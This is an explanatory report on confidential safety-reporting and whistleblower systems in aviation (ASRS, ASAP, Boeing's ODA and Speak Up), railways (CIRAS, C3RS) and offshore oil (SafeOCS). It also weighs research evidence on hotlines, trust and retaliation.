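By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics.

Most reports now reach NASA through an airline. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to renew approval of the reporting forms, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 (85 per cent) from their own reporting systems. So most reporters have already told their employer. NASA's main contribution in these cases is to spread the information to other airlines, which nobody could do before the TWA crash.

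The cost is low. NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process the reports, or roughly $24 each at that volume.

The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA sponsors the system, so it has an interest in making that claim. But pilots' unions sit on the advisory committee and would have strong reason to publicise a breach. NASA also destroys the names, so it holds few that could be leaked.

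The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. The number can also rise because another airline starts forwarding its reports to NASA. Two pilots may report the same event, while a more serious one goes unreported. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample.

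A single good report from a pilot can establish that a chart is confusing and explain why, even if no one knows how many other pilots misread it.

### Review committees at the airlines

Many of the reports that airlines forward begin in an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which an airline sets up by agreement with the FAA and usually a union. An ASAP is only partly a third-party channel, because the employer receives the report along with two outsiders.

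If the captain reports her descent through her airline's programme, the report goes to an event review committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee decides whether the report qualifies and what should follow. It normally rejects a report that involves a crime, drugs or alcohol, falsified records or a deliberate disregard for safety. If it accepts the report, the FAA does not seek a penalty. The committee might ask the captain to take more training or the airline to change a procedure.

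The three members work by consensus, like the Hanford council. But if they cannot agree on how to resolve a possible violation, FAA guidance leaves the decision to the agency's representative, which gives the airline and the union a reason to reach agreement.

The committee can do more for the captain than NASA can. It knows which airline she works for, one of its members represents the company that wrote the procedure, and it can find out whether the change took place. But according to NASA's paper on confidential reporting, the company may be tempted to suppress information that would embarrass it or expose it to a lawsuit. People may also be less candid about their mistakes when their employer will hear about them.

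According to a legal article at Corporate Compliance Insights, airlines in the programme keep full discretion to discipline staff except over "sole-source" reports, unless they agree otherwise with the union. A report is sole-source if the company knows about the event only because the worker reported it. If the captain's airline also has the radar data, it may still be able to punish her for the descent.

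By late 2008, the pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Delta and the regional airline Comair had all lapsed because the airlines and unions could not agree on how well the reports should protect pilots from company discipline. American had pioneered such programmes with its pilots in 1994. The FAA urged the airlines and unions to start again but could not make them, since participation was voluntary. American and Delta later restarted theirs.

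During a lapse, pilots could still report to NASA and ask the FAA for its waiver, but they no longer had a committee to take a problem straight to the airline and propose a solution. The Hanford council had collapsed in much the same way when one contractor withdrew. Aviation was better off because it had a second channel that neither the airline nor the union could close.

Even when a programme is running, a fall in reports is hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a programme for smaller operators, recorded 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests seasonal variation, safer flying and better training as explanations, but acknowledges that fewer people may have been taking part.

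### When the worker accuses the manufacturer

Connell's slides list a whistleblowing system among the things that ASRS is not. The difference is easiest to see at Boeing, where some employees' job is to tell the company when its aircraft do not meet the rules.

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates some of the work to a group inside the manufacturer, called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Members of Boeing's ODA unit approve designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

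Suppose a Boeing engineer decides that a part does not comply, and a manager presses her to approve it because a customer is waiting. NASA would accept her report, as it would anyone's, but it would remove the details that identified her and probably Boeing's name. It could then send an alert about the part, but it would not investigate the manager.

The waiver would not help the Boeing engineer, because she has not broken a rule. She is afraid of her employer, and the FAA's promise not to punish her does not stop Boeing from giving her a smaller raise. The captain was afraid of the regulator, which could remove that fear by giving up some of its own power. The engineer needs somebody who can overrule the company, and a remedy if it retaliates.

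| Route | Who receives the report | If she reports her own mistake | If she challenges her employer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | The FAA may waive its penalty | NASA may send an alert, but cannot restrain the employer |
| ASAP | A committee of company, union and regulator | The FAA seeks no penalty if the committee accepts the report | The employer has a seat on the committee |
| Speak Up | Boeing | Boeing decides | Boeing examines its own conduct |
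| FAA hotline | The FAA | No automatic waiver | The FAA can investigate and require a correction |
| AIR21 complaint | OSHA | No immunity for the mistake | OSHA can order reinstatement and back pay |

Congress passed AIR21, the whistleblower law for aviation, in 2000 as part of an industry funding act, the Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century. The law originally covered airlines and their contractors, and Congress expressly extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020. Aviation workers have half as long to file a complaint as nuclear workers, but the "contributing factor" test is the same.

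OSHA investigates the retaliation and passes the safety allegation to the FAA. The engineer can also report directly to the FAA through its hotline, with or without giving her name. The hotline belongs to an audit office separate from the staff who supervise manufacturers day to day. This separation matters because the engineer may also disagree with those staff.

Complaints under AIR21 can take years to resolve. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's plant in South Carolina, filed one in 2017, alleging that the company had punished him for raising concerns about defects. OSHA found for Boeing, and Barnett asked for a hearing. He died in March 2024 with the case still before a judge, and no court ruled on his complaint. AIR21 gave him no right to take the delayed case to federal court.

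### Speak Up and the expert panel

Boeing's own channel is an online portal called Speak Up. Employees can use it to report a problem without going through their managers, but the report still goes to Boeing.

Congress asked outsiders to examine how well this and the rest of Boeing's safety system worked. In 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, it passed a law to reform how the FAA certifies aircraft and to require an expert review of the delegated units. The panel, whose members came from the aviation industry and government, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, studied seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six company sites. Its report to the FAA contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

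The report appeared on 26 February 2024, seven weeks after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, which brought the report far more attention. But the experts had started work long before the accident and did not investigate it.

The panel found what Koenig (2024) of the Associated Press calls a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety. Employees who checked aircraft for the FAA doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. According to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, the panel traced some of this fear to managers' conflicts of interest.

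Boeing had already changed the management of its ODA unit, which gave supervisors fewer chances to interfere. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), the company could still retaliate through pay and through "furlough ranking", the order in which it would lay people off. An engineer ranked a few places lower will find it very hard to prove why, and she may not find out about it until the next round of cuts.

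The panel's other main complaint was that Boeing offered several ways to report a problem and workers did not know which to use. The Seattle Times' *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* (2024) adds that many did not trust the company to keep their reports anonymous. Workers often could not tell whether anybody had fixed what they reported, and about 95 per cent did not know who Boeing's chief safety officer was. Tracy Dillinger, a member of the panel, said that workers needed to know whom to approach "when the processes don't work".

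Adding another reporting channel can make things worse if nobody explains what it is for. Someone who reports a loose fastening through the wrong portal and hears nothing may conclude that the company doesn't care, when the report went to a department that cannot deal with it.

Boeing had also been teaching its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen". The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening. Boeing was asking workers to speak up without putting the same effort into getting managers to hear them.

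Boeing said that reports through Speak Up had risen by 500 per cent in a year. Employees may have trusted the portal more, but they may also have had more to report after the January accident, or Boeing may have been advertising the portal heavily. The company did not say what happened to the people who made the reports or how many reports it had confirmed, whereas Millstone had counted how many concerns turned out to be justified.

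The panel's interviews show that fear existed among the people responsible for certifying aircraft, but not how common it was across Boeing. The experts did not decide whether managers had retaliated against any particular person. They looked for Boeing's own evidence that its safety programmes worked, and found that the company had produced no quantifiable measures.

According to The Seattle Times, the panel found that the FAA as well as Boeing had overruled findings by the employees who certified aircraft. Although they may sometimes have had good technical reasons, an engineer whose judgement the FAA has already rejected will not have much faith in its hotline.

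### What changed afterwards

The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in September 2024. *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (FAA, 2024) assigns 44 to Boeing, seven to the agency and two to both, and says the FAA is tracking each one to completion.

In April 2024 the FAA also made safety management systems (SMS) compulsory for large aircraft manufacturers. These are formal procedures for finding hazards, assessing their seriousness and checking that remedies work. Boeing had agreed to adopt one in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, but the Senate Commerce Committee complained in a 2024 statement that the result fell short of "a real SMS with teeth". The new rule requires a confidential way for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal, though the manufacturer runs it.

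In May 2024 Boeing gave the FAA a plan for improving safety and quality, with six measures the agency could use to track its progress. They include hours of rework, parts shortages and whether employees have mastered their jobs. Bad work should become rarer if these measures improve, but they would not show whether an engineer had approved a part against her judgement.

The FAA alleged this sort of pressure in September 2025, when it proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency said a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. These events happened before the panel reported or just as it did, so they do not show that its recommendations failed. The case does show the regulator seeking to penalise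 interference with the ODA member's judgement without waiting for her to prove that she lost her job or pay.

Three months earlier, the FAA had renewed Boeing's authority to certify aircraft on its behalf for another three years. The employees who do that work still depend on Boeing for their pay.

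## Railways and offshore oil: confidential reporting of near misses

A pilot who reports her own mistake to NASA may escape the regulator's penalty, but NASA cannot stop her airline from punishing her. Two railway reporting systems also offer workers some protection from their employers. Britain's CIRAS keeps the worker's name from the company. The American system, C3RS, does the same and also requires the company to give up some of its power to discipline workers. Most of the large American freight railways have been unwilling to give up that power.

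### CIRAS and the answer from the company

After a train crash at Greenock in 1994, the operator ScotRail commissioned a study that linked many unsafe incidents to human error. ScotRail then gave a grant to John Davies, a psychology professor at the University of Strathclyde, to investigate. His team interviewed drivers to find out why they pass red signals, but the drivers also described poor working conditions that nobody had reported. According to the university's *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting*, staff didn't report these problems because they feared being implicated or felt pressure to meet targets and cut costs.

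The team developed the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS) and tested it at ScotRail. According to Times Higher Education, the researchers kept the database on a computer with no network connection and put the data in a safe every night. They also replaced place names with a code that only two of them knew, because on a quiet route the location could have identified the driver.

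Suppose a train driver today finds a platform signal hard to see. He contacts CIRAS, whose staff ask for details, remove anything that could identify him and send the concern to the company responsible. CIRAS cannot make the company move the signal, but it does pass the company's reply back to the driver, whereas a pilot who writes to NASA may never learn what was decided.

CIRAS became a national system after a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London on 5 October 1999 and hit a high-speed train, killing 31 people. CIRAS's *Key Messages* (2017) notes that internal channels had failed to resolve concerns about drivers passing red signals. Morse, in a history for the system's 25th anniversary, adds that the industry attributed 85 per cent of such incidents to driver error. The safety regulator had been encouraging a "no blame" culture, but drivers seemed too ready to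 accept responsibility, perhaps to end a distressing investigation sooner. Other causes, such as a badly placed signal, could then go unrecorded.

An industry working group divided the country into three regions and put the work out to tender, according to an account of the scheme held by the Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail safety regulator. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the crash, supported CIRAS but hoped the industry's culture would eventually make it unnecessary.

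Railway companies have paid for CIRAS since its early years. In the late 1990s, Great North Eastern Railways paid £40,000 to enrol its safety-critical staff. Organisations now join as paying members. A charitable trust ran the system until 2008, when the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, took over. When CIRAS turned 25, RSSB's chief executive, Mark Phillips, was also a CIRAS director. CIRAS is therefore outside any single employer's chain of command, but the industry pays for it and helps to govern it.

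CIRAS's own figures show rapid growth after RSSB opened it to everyone working on the railway, from a little over 300 reports in 2008–09 to 855 in 2011–12. It counted 32 "tangible changes" in 2008–09 and said that half of the reports in 2011–12 led to "positive action". The two terms may not mean the same thing, and RSSB had also tightened the screening of reports. In 2011–12, 30 per cent of reports contained information that was new to the company.

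The University of Strathclyde claims in its summary that 45 per cent of 2,228 reports between 2008 and 2012 led to tangible safety improvements. That is hard to reconcile with the annual figures, which add up to about 2,400 reports. To reach the claimed number of improvements, about 63 per cent of the reports in 2010–11 would have had to lead to one, a higher share than in any of the other three years. The university wrote the summary for a national assessment that rewards research for its practical impact, so it had a reason to prefer a high figure. CIRAS restricts its 2023–24 data to members, so more recent totals are not public.

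Some individual cases are more convincing. A report that drivers might pass a red signal at platform 9 of London's Liverpool Street station led to a review of the signals and a change in how trains operated there. The industry rewrote its rules for emergency speed restrictions after another report showed that drivers had found a loophole that let them exceed the limit.

### How C3RS works

Under the US Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, an injured railway worker can get compensation only by showing that the company was negligent. Each side can therefore gain or save money by blaming the other, which discourages both from talking openly about an accident. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) describes this as part of the background to C3RS ("close call" is the American railways' term for a near miss). The Federal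 Railroad Administration (FRA) had also seen no major fall in accidents caused by human error over the previous decade.

If a conductor takes a train through a switch set for the wrong track and damages the switch, under C3RS he immediately tells his manager about the damage and sends a report to NASA. NASA handles the report much as it does a pilot's, removing the identifying details and giving him a strip that proves he reported.

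The report then goes to a peer review team at his railway, with members from the workforce, management and FRA. The team keeps asking why the event happened until it reaches a cause that somebody can correct. If the conductor couldn't see the switch's position, the team might recommend a reflective marker. It can arrange some changes itself, but senior managers must usually approve anything expensive. Airlines' review committees also have members from the workforce, management and the regulator, but pilots report directly to their airline, whereas C3RS reports go to NASA first.

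An agreement between the conductor's railway, FRA and usually a union protects him from company discipline as well as penalties from the regulator. Conductors and engineers (train drivers) also need a certificate to work. FRA used to waive the rules that would have required participating railways to revoke certificates over reported mistakes. In April 2026 it made this protection part of its regulations.

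Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) excludes several kinds of event from that protection:

- events that injured someone, released hazardous material or caused damage above a reporting threshold
- accidents at road crossings
- deliberate violations and crimes, including prohibited use of alcohol or drugs
- prohibited use of a personal electronic device

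The agreements also exclude events that a manager or an FRA inspector witnessed. NASA may accept a report without knowing about the witness, so the peer review team can still withdraw the protection, but only by consensus. That consensus must include the representatives of any union on the team.

### The four pilots

FRA tested C3RS at parts of two freight railways, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and at two passenger railways, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, for about five years each. Ranney and colleagues report the results by site number, with the freight railways as sites 1 and 4.

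| Site | Change in derailments | Compared with | Staff willing to report, start and end | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, freight | Human-error derailments per car moved fell 41% | A similar site on the same railway, with no significant change | About half, then 83% | Left later |
| 2, passenger | Derailments caused by damaged switches were 30% lower when staff used C3RS | Months before C3RS or without reports of damaged switches | About half, then 83% | Stayed |
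| 3, passenger | Yard derailments fell 20%, not statistically significant | Its own earlier record | Not available | Stayed |
| 4, freight | All derailments fell 32% | A comparison site, where they fell 40% | 82%, then 62% | Left |

Site 4 shows why the comparison matters. Without it, a fall of 32 per cent would have looked like a success.

Site 1 provides the best evidence that C3RS reduced derailments, but it started with 4.85 human-error derailments per 100,000 cars moved, more than twice the rate at its comparison site. A site with an unusually bad record has more room to improve and often improves without any intervention. Site 1's final rate of 2.87 was still above the comparison site's 2.35. The cost of its human-error incidents also fell by 53 per cent, but that result was not statistically significant, and the calculation excluded a month in which one derailment cost more than $2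 million.

Staff at Site 2 explained how reporting might prevent a derailment. Crews had sometimes tried to repair a damaged switch themselves to avoid discipline, and a bad repair could derail the next train. Once C3RS protected them, they reported the damage to their managers, who sent qualified staff. The evaluators chose which months to compare based on this explanation, so their statistical test is weaker than one planned in advance. Injuries at Site 2 were also 18 per cent lower while the team was making relevant safety changes, and returned to their old level when that work slowed.

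Discipline hearings at Site 3 fell by 39 per cent, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month, saving an estimated $890,000. The drop suggests that the railway kept its agreement not to discipline staff for many of the mistakes they reported. Because of that agreement, the drop doesn't show that staff made fewer mistakes.

Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but many gave too little detail to be useful. Some workers seemed to treat C3RS mainly as a way to avoid punishment. The railway disciplined one worker for an offence related to his report, and he lost six months' work. Of the staff who were unwilling to report by the end, 55 per cent said it was too much bother, 29 per cent feared punishment and 23 per cent expected nothing to change.

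Even so, Site 4's workers rated their supervisors as fairer at the end of the pilot than at the start. Ratings of supervisors rose at all four sites, including one where C3RS had largely failed, so something else may have contributed. The evaluation has other weaknesses. FRA paid for it, an FRA employee was one of the authors, and local managers chose which workers the evaluators interviewed. Speeding was the most common subject of reports, but the evaluators found no reliable way to tell whether speeding had decreased.

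### What later evaluations found

C3RS has since spread to many more railways, but the evidence that it prevents accidents has not become much stronger. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that participating railways had lower accident rates than other railways in some comparisons but not all. Those comparisons could not separate the effect of C3RS from the effects of other safety measures. Only one of the railways studied, Metro-North in the New York area, formally tracked whether its corrections worked.

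The evaluators also classified 232 corrections. About 44 per cent were administrative, such as a new procedure or a written notice, and 27 per cent were symbolic, such as signs. Only 16 per cent were engineering changes. A notice is much quicker to arrange than new equipment, but it relies on workers remembering it when they are tired.

Reports fell by 64 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut train services. By May 2024 they had not returned to their 2018 peak, even though more railways had joined.

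A recent trial at a large freight railway went less smoothly than the better pilots. It covered engineers and conductors at three terminals, and each terminal had its own peer review team. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes low trust among employees, whose reports often lacked detail. The trial was planned for 12 months and was later extended to about 18. The railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had some reason to expect this one to end too.

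Keeping the teams local also had a drawback. One team thought other terminals probably used the same outdated terminology it had corrected at its own, but did not recommend that they change it. The evaluators collected their information during the first nine months and did not measure accidents, so they could not say whether the trial made the railway safer.

### Why the large freight railways resisted

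In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic chemicals. The next month all seven of the country's largest freight railways, known as Class I railways, promised to join C3RS, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting program*. Two and a half years later, none had fully joined. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reports that BNSF and Norfolk Southern had begun partial trials, and that railways complained the programme was cumbersome and no better than their own systems.

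Discipline was a major obstacle. The railways worried that someone could keep making the same mistake and avoid punishment by reporting it each time, so they wanted to be able to discipline repeat offenders. Their trade body, the Association of American Railroads, pointed to aviation as a model.

The experience at Site 4 gives this worry some support. But in aviation, a pilot's earlier reports do not disqualify her from the FAA's waiver, although a finding of violation in the previous five years does. If a railway counted reports against workers, the most candid would lose protection first.

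Unions answered that the companies' own hotlines were a poor substitute because workers feared retaliation for using them, according to Fortune (2024). Jeremy Ferguson, president of the conductors' union SMART-TD, said that Norfolk Southern's agreement to try C3RS would let members report unsafe conditions without that fear. At Site 4, the freight railway wanted every member of a crew to report before any of them received protection, which might have produced fuller accounts. Local union officials supported the idea, but their national union did not.

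FRA had set up a working group to negotiate a standard agreement, but disbanded it in March 2025 after deciding that more meetings were unlikely to help. Its 2026 rule makes joining C3RS simpler but still leaves the decision to each railway. The rule also lets FRA and a railway sign an agreement without a union. Unions warned that workers would trust such a programme less and report fewer close calls. FRA agreed that unions strengthen C3RS, but said requiring their signature could exclude workers without a union and slow the programme's growth.

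Most participants in C3RS in 2026 are passenger railways and small freight lines. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, updated in March, lists New Jersey Transit, the Philadelphia-area operator SEPTA and a Norfolk Southern pilot. In early 2024 C3RS covered about 32,000 workers, while the large freight railways employed more than 100,000. A bill introduced in Congress in February would require all Class I railways and Amtrak to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*. That would stop a company from leaving as soon as it disliked the terms, but two years is much shorter than the original pilots, and workers may again wonder what will happen when the period ends.

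### SafeOCS and protection by statute

Railways also disagreed about who should hold the reports. The union SMART told its members that reports from the Union Pacific pilot went to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal agency that collects data and does not regulate railways. NASA later took over collecting the reports. Ranney and colleagues found that the freight railway at Site 1 objected to using NASA, partly because it doubted that a national database would keep the company and its workers anonymous.

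The statistics bureau also runs SafeOCS for the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. SafeOCS collects reports of near misses on offshore oil and gas installations. (OCS stands for outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control.) Reporting a near miss is voluntary, but regulations require companies to report certain equipment failures.

A federal law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, protects the identity of anyone who reports to SafeOCS and allows the bureau to use the information only for statistical purposes. Without the reporter's consent, the bureau may not give the regulator an identifiable report to use in an enforcement case. An employee who deliberately discloses such a report can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

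Suppose a rig worker reports that a crane dropped a load close to a colleague. The bureau can study the report alongside similar ones and publish what they have in common, which may help other operators. But it can't send the regulator to that rig. If the crane is still dangerous, the worker must also tell his employer or the regulator, and the statistical law doesn't protect him when he does.

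## What the evidence shows about trust and retaliation

NASA, CIRAS and the NRC all publish how many reports they receive. These counts are hard to interpret because they depend on both how many hazards workers see and how willing workers are to report them.

### Two plants with the same number of reports

In each of two imaginary plants, workers saw 100 hazards last year and reported 20 of them. This year each plant received 40 reports.

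At the first plant, a new manager has treated people fairly when they complain. Workers again saw 100 hazards, but this time they reported 40. At the second, the company has cut maintenance. Workers there saw 200 hazards and, as before, reported one in five, which is also 40. Reports doubled at both plants, at the first because workers were twice as willing to report and at the second because there were twice as many hazards. Anyone who looks only at the number of reports can't tell which of these happened.

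The share of reports that investigators confirm does not distinguish the two plants. If investigators confirm half the reports, they will confirm 20 at each plant. At Millstone, the number of concerns doubled while the share that the company substantiated stayed level, which could have happened at either of the two plants.

An independent count of hazards would help more. Suppose inspectors find 50 hazards for themselves at the first plant each year. Workers had already reported 10 of them last year and 20 this year, so the share they report has risen from 20 to 40 per cent. At the second plant it would still be 20 per cent. This comparison assumes that inspectors and workers notice the same sorts of hazard, which is only partly true. An inspector can find a corroded pipe, but will often miss a signature for a test that nobody carried out.

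### Workers who stay silent

A workplace where people are afraid to report hazards can look safe if it is judged by its count of confirmed retaliation. Suppose 100 workers at a plant each see a hazard, and 50 report it. Managers punish five of those who report. Four of the five complain to the government, which upholds one complaint, so the count is one.

At a fourth plant, workers expect to be punished for speaking up, so only two of the 100 who see a hazard report it. Managers punish one of the two, who doesn't file a complaint because he fears making things worse. The plant therefore has no retaliation complaints on record, even though its managers punished half of the people who spoke up, compared with a tenth at the third plant. Any count of retaliation also leaves out the 98 workers who said nothing.

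At St. Lucie, for example, the NRC confirmed that operators were afraid but substantiated no retaliation.

A channel that works can also increase the number of punishments. If all 100 workers at the third plant began to report, and managers still punished one in ten, the number of punishments would double without any increase in the risk to each reporter. Measuring that risk requires knowing how many people reported, and measuring fear also requires finding the people who saw a problem and kept quiet.

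Surveys can find some of the people who see wrongdoing but don't report it. *When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) describes a survey of a military base by whistleblowing researcher Marcia Miceli and her colleagues, who received 3,288 questionnaires. They asked whether respondents had seen wrongdoing and whether they had told a supervisor, someone else inside the organisation, an outsider or nobody. In a 2007 survey of American employees, more than half had witnessed misconduct at their company within the past year, and more than two in five of those witnesses had not reported it. But surveys only help if people trust them, and workers at some Energy Department sites did not.

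### Experiments on who should run a hotline

Researchers can show everyone in an experiment the same wrongdoing and change only the reporting channel. Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2009) tested whether people would be more willing to report fraud through an anonymous hotline if an outsider ran it (*An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards*).

Their first experiment compared a hotline with stronger safeguards, including an outside administrator, to a company-run hotline with weaker safeguards. Participants were more willing to use the weaker one, which the researchers had not expected. In a later experiment, the two hotlines differed only in who administered them, and participants again preferred the company's.

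*Are organizations hindering employee whistleblowing?* (Journal of Accountancy, 2014), co-written by one of the same researchers, appears to describe this study. According to the article, more than 90 managers took part, and employees would rather report wrongdoing to their own organisation than to outsiders. But managers may have less need of an outsider than their staff do.

When other researchers tested the same question for lower-level employees, participants were instead more willing to report wrongdoing if an outsider ran the channel. The researchers also varied how powerful the wrongdoer was and whether other people had witnessed the act. Witnesses are often less likely to report something if others saw it too, and the outside channel reduced this effect. But the participants were apparently students, so rank may not explain why the two studies disagree.

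The answer may also depend on the workplace and the person. *Under which conditions are whistleblowing "best practices" best?* (Zhang, Pany and Reckers, 2013) examines this question, including the role of proactivity, a person's readiness to take the initiative.

A company can't use these experiments to predict how many more reports an outside hotline would bring, because they measured only what people said they would do, and telling a researcher that you would report your boss carries no risk. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that the factors associated with an intention to report differed from those associated with actually reporting.

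Most of this research also concerns reports of fraud or other misconduct, which differ from a pilot's report that she herself misread a chart. A hotline vendor usually passes reports to the employer, so workers who prefer the company's own hotline to a vendor's would not necessarily prefer their manager to the NRC.

### Names, follow-up and weak claims

The experiments give more consistent support for hiding the reporter's identity. In *Whistleblowing in public accounting*, auditors were significantly less likely to say they would report a colleague if the reporting format disclosed their identity. There was no significant difference between anonymous reporting and a promise to protect their identity, which is encouraging for confidential systems such as ASRS and CIRAS. The auditors were also more willing to report if they trusted their firm to investigate and act.

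Full anonymity can make that follow-up less likely. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) reports that accounting professors Jacob Rose and James Hunton found "disturbing unintended consequences" when they studied how anonymous channels affect investigations. The Journal of Accountancy reports that audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, thought anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend resources on them. A study of 84 senior internal auditors produced similar results.

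In some laboratory experiments, people make real decisions within a game, which avoids relying on stated intentions. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour. It also led to claims without merit, which gave the participants acting as prosecutors less reason to investigate. The NRC's initial test for retaliation complaints helps with this problem, though a strict test can also turn away workers with a good claim but little evidence.

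*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a later experiment with an internal reporting system in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant. Almost nobody reported anything, and misconduct was more common with the system than without it. The experiment was a game and cannot reproduce the politics of a power station, but workers there also have little reason to report if nothing will happen as a result.

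### Testing real company hotlines

In *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested whether companies' hotlines worked. He drew a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized American companies and sent nearly all of them four messages over two months, in random order, by web form or email. The messages were about bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. Each described something that might become misconduct and asked what to do. He checked for an answer about two weeks later.

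A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line or a link to the wrong page. One email hotline accepted messages only from the company's own accounts, so nobody could use it anonymously. At another company, the woman who answered the phone told a caller he had the wrong number. She then used caller ID to call him back, said he had reached the right number after all, and offered to take an anonymous report, although she already had his phone number.

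Third-party providers ran more than 90 per cent of the hotlines in Soltes's study, though he notes that earlier research had advised companies to keep reporting and investigation in-house. His figure may be specific to large American companies. In a survey described in *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, 41 per cent of organisations ran their hotline programme entirely themselves and 11 per cent outsourced it entirely. A company that hires a vendor still has to check that the line works.

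In 13 per cent of the sample, the company's code of conduct discouraged anonymous reporting. Companies with several recent regulatory violations were more likely to discourage it. They may have wanted names so that they could investigate faster, or they may have wanted fewer reports.

*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that about 10 per cent of companies failed to answer in time. This counts against the idea that companies routinely ignore their hotlines.

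But a prompt answer may be a poor one. In the bribery message, a city councillor who could influence planning decisions affecting the company had asked to use its car park for his child's school. Most companies asked for more information. Of the 46 that gave a definite answer straight away, about half said yes and half said no.

Soltes did not send follow-up messages, so the study could not show whether companies investigated well, and no real employee was at risk of retaliation. He quotes a manager at ADT, a security company, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year and that, before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the actionable ones. Over two years, the company received at least seven calls about one theft scheme, which cost it more than $100,000. The manager thought that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

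### More reports and fewer lawsuits

The best available data suggest that the number of internal reports a company receives does not mainly reflect how much is going wrong there. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were lower.

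Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch gave figures from an earlier version that covered more than 900 companies in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They measured how actively each company used its system, partly by counting reports. The table compares companies one standard deviation apart on this measure, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one.

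| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The researchers think that reports let managers deal with problems before they become lawsuits. The figures are consistent with this, and the researchers found no sign that companies with heavily used systems had more reports made about them to regulators. But the companies that used their systems most tended to be older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use theirs heavily. Good managers may both attract reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case extra reports alone would achieve less than the table suggests.

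Lawsuits are also a poor measure of safety, because a company could settle disputes with employees early and still leave a faulty valve in place. Still, the study weakens the case for treating a high number of reports as bad news, which may reassure a manager deciding whether to advertise a hotline.

### Does going outside bring worse retaliation?

Researchers compared 394 whistleblowers with 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet, and found heavy retaliation. In an interview, India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, one of them says that 69 per cent of those who reported internally lost their jobs or had to resign or retire, as did about 84 per cent of those who reported externally.

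Neither figure is likely to apply to everyone who reports a problem. People whose supervisor thanks them and fixes the problem are much less likely to think of themselves as whistleblowers or come to a researcher's attention. The same is true of people who report confidentially and whose employer never finds out. A study of known whistleblowers therefore tends to leave out people for whom a confidential channel worked.

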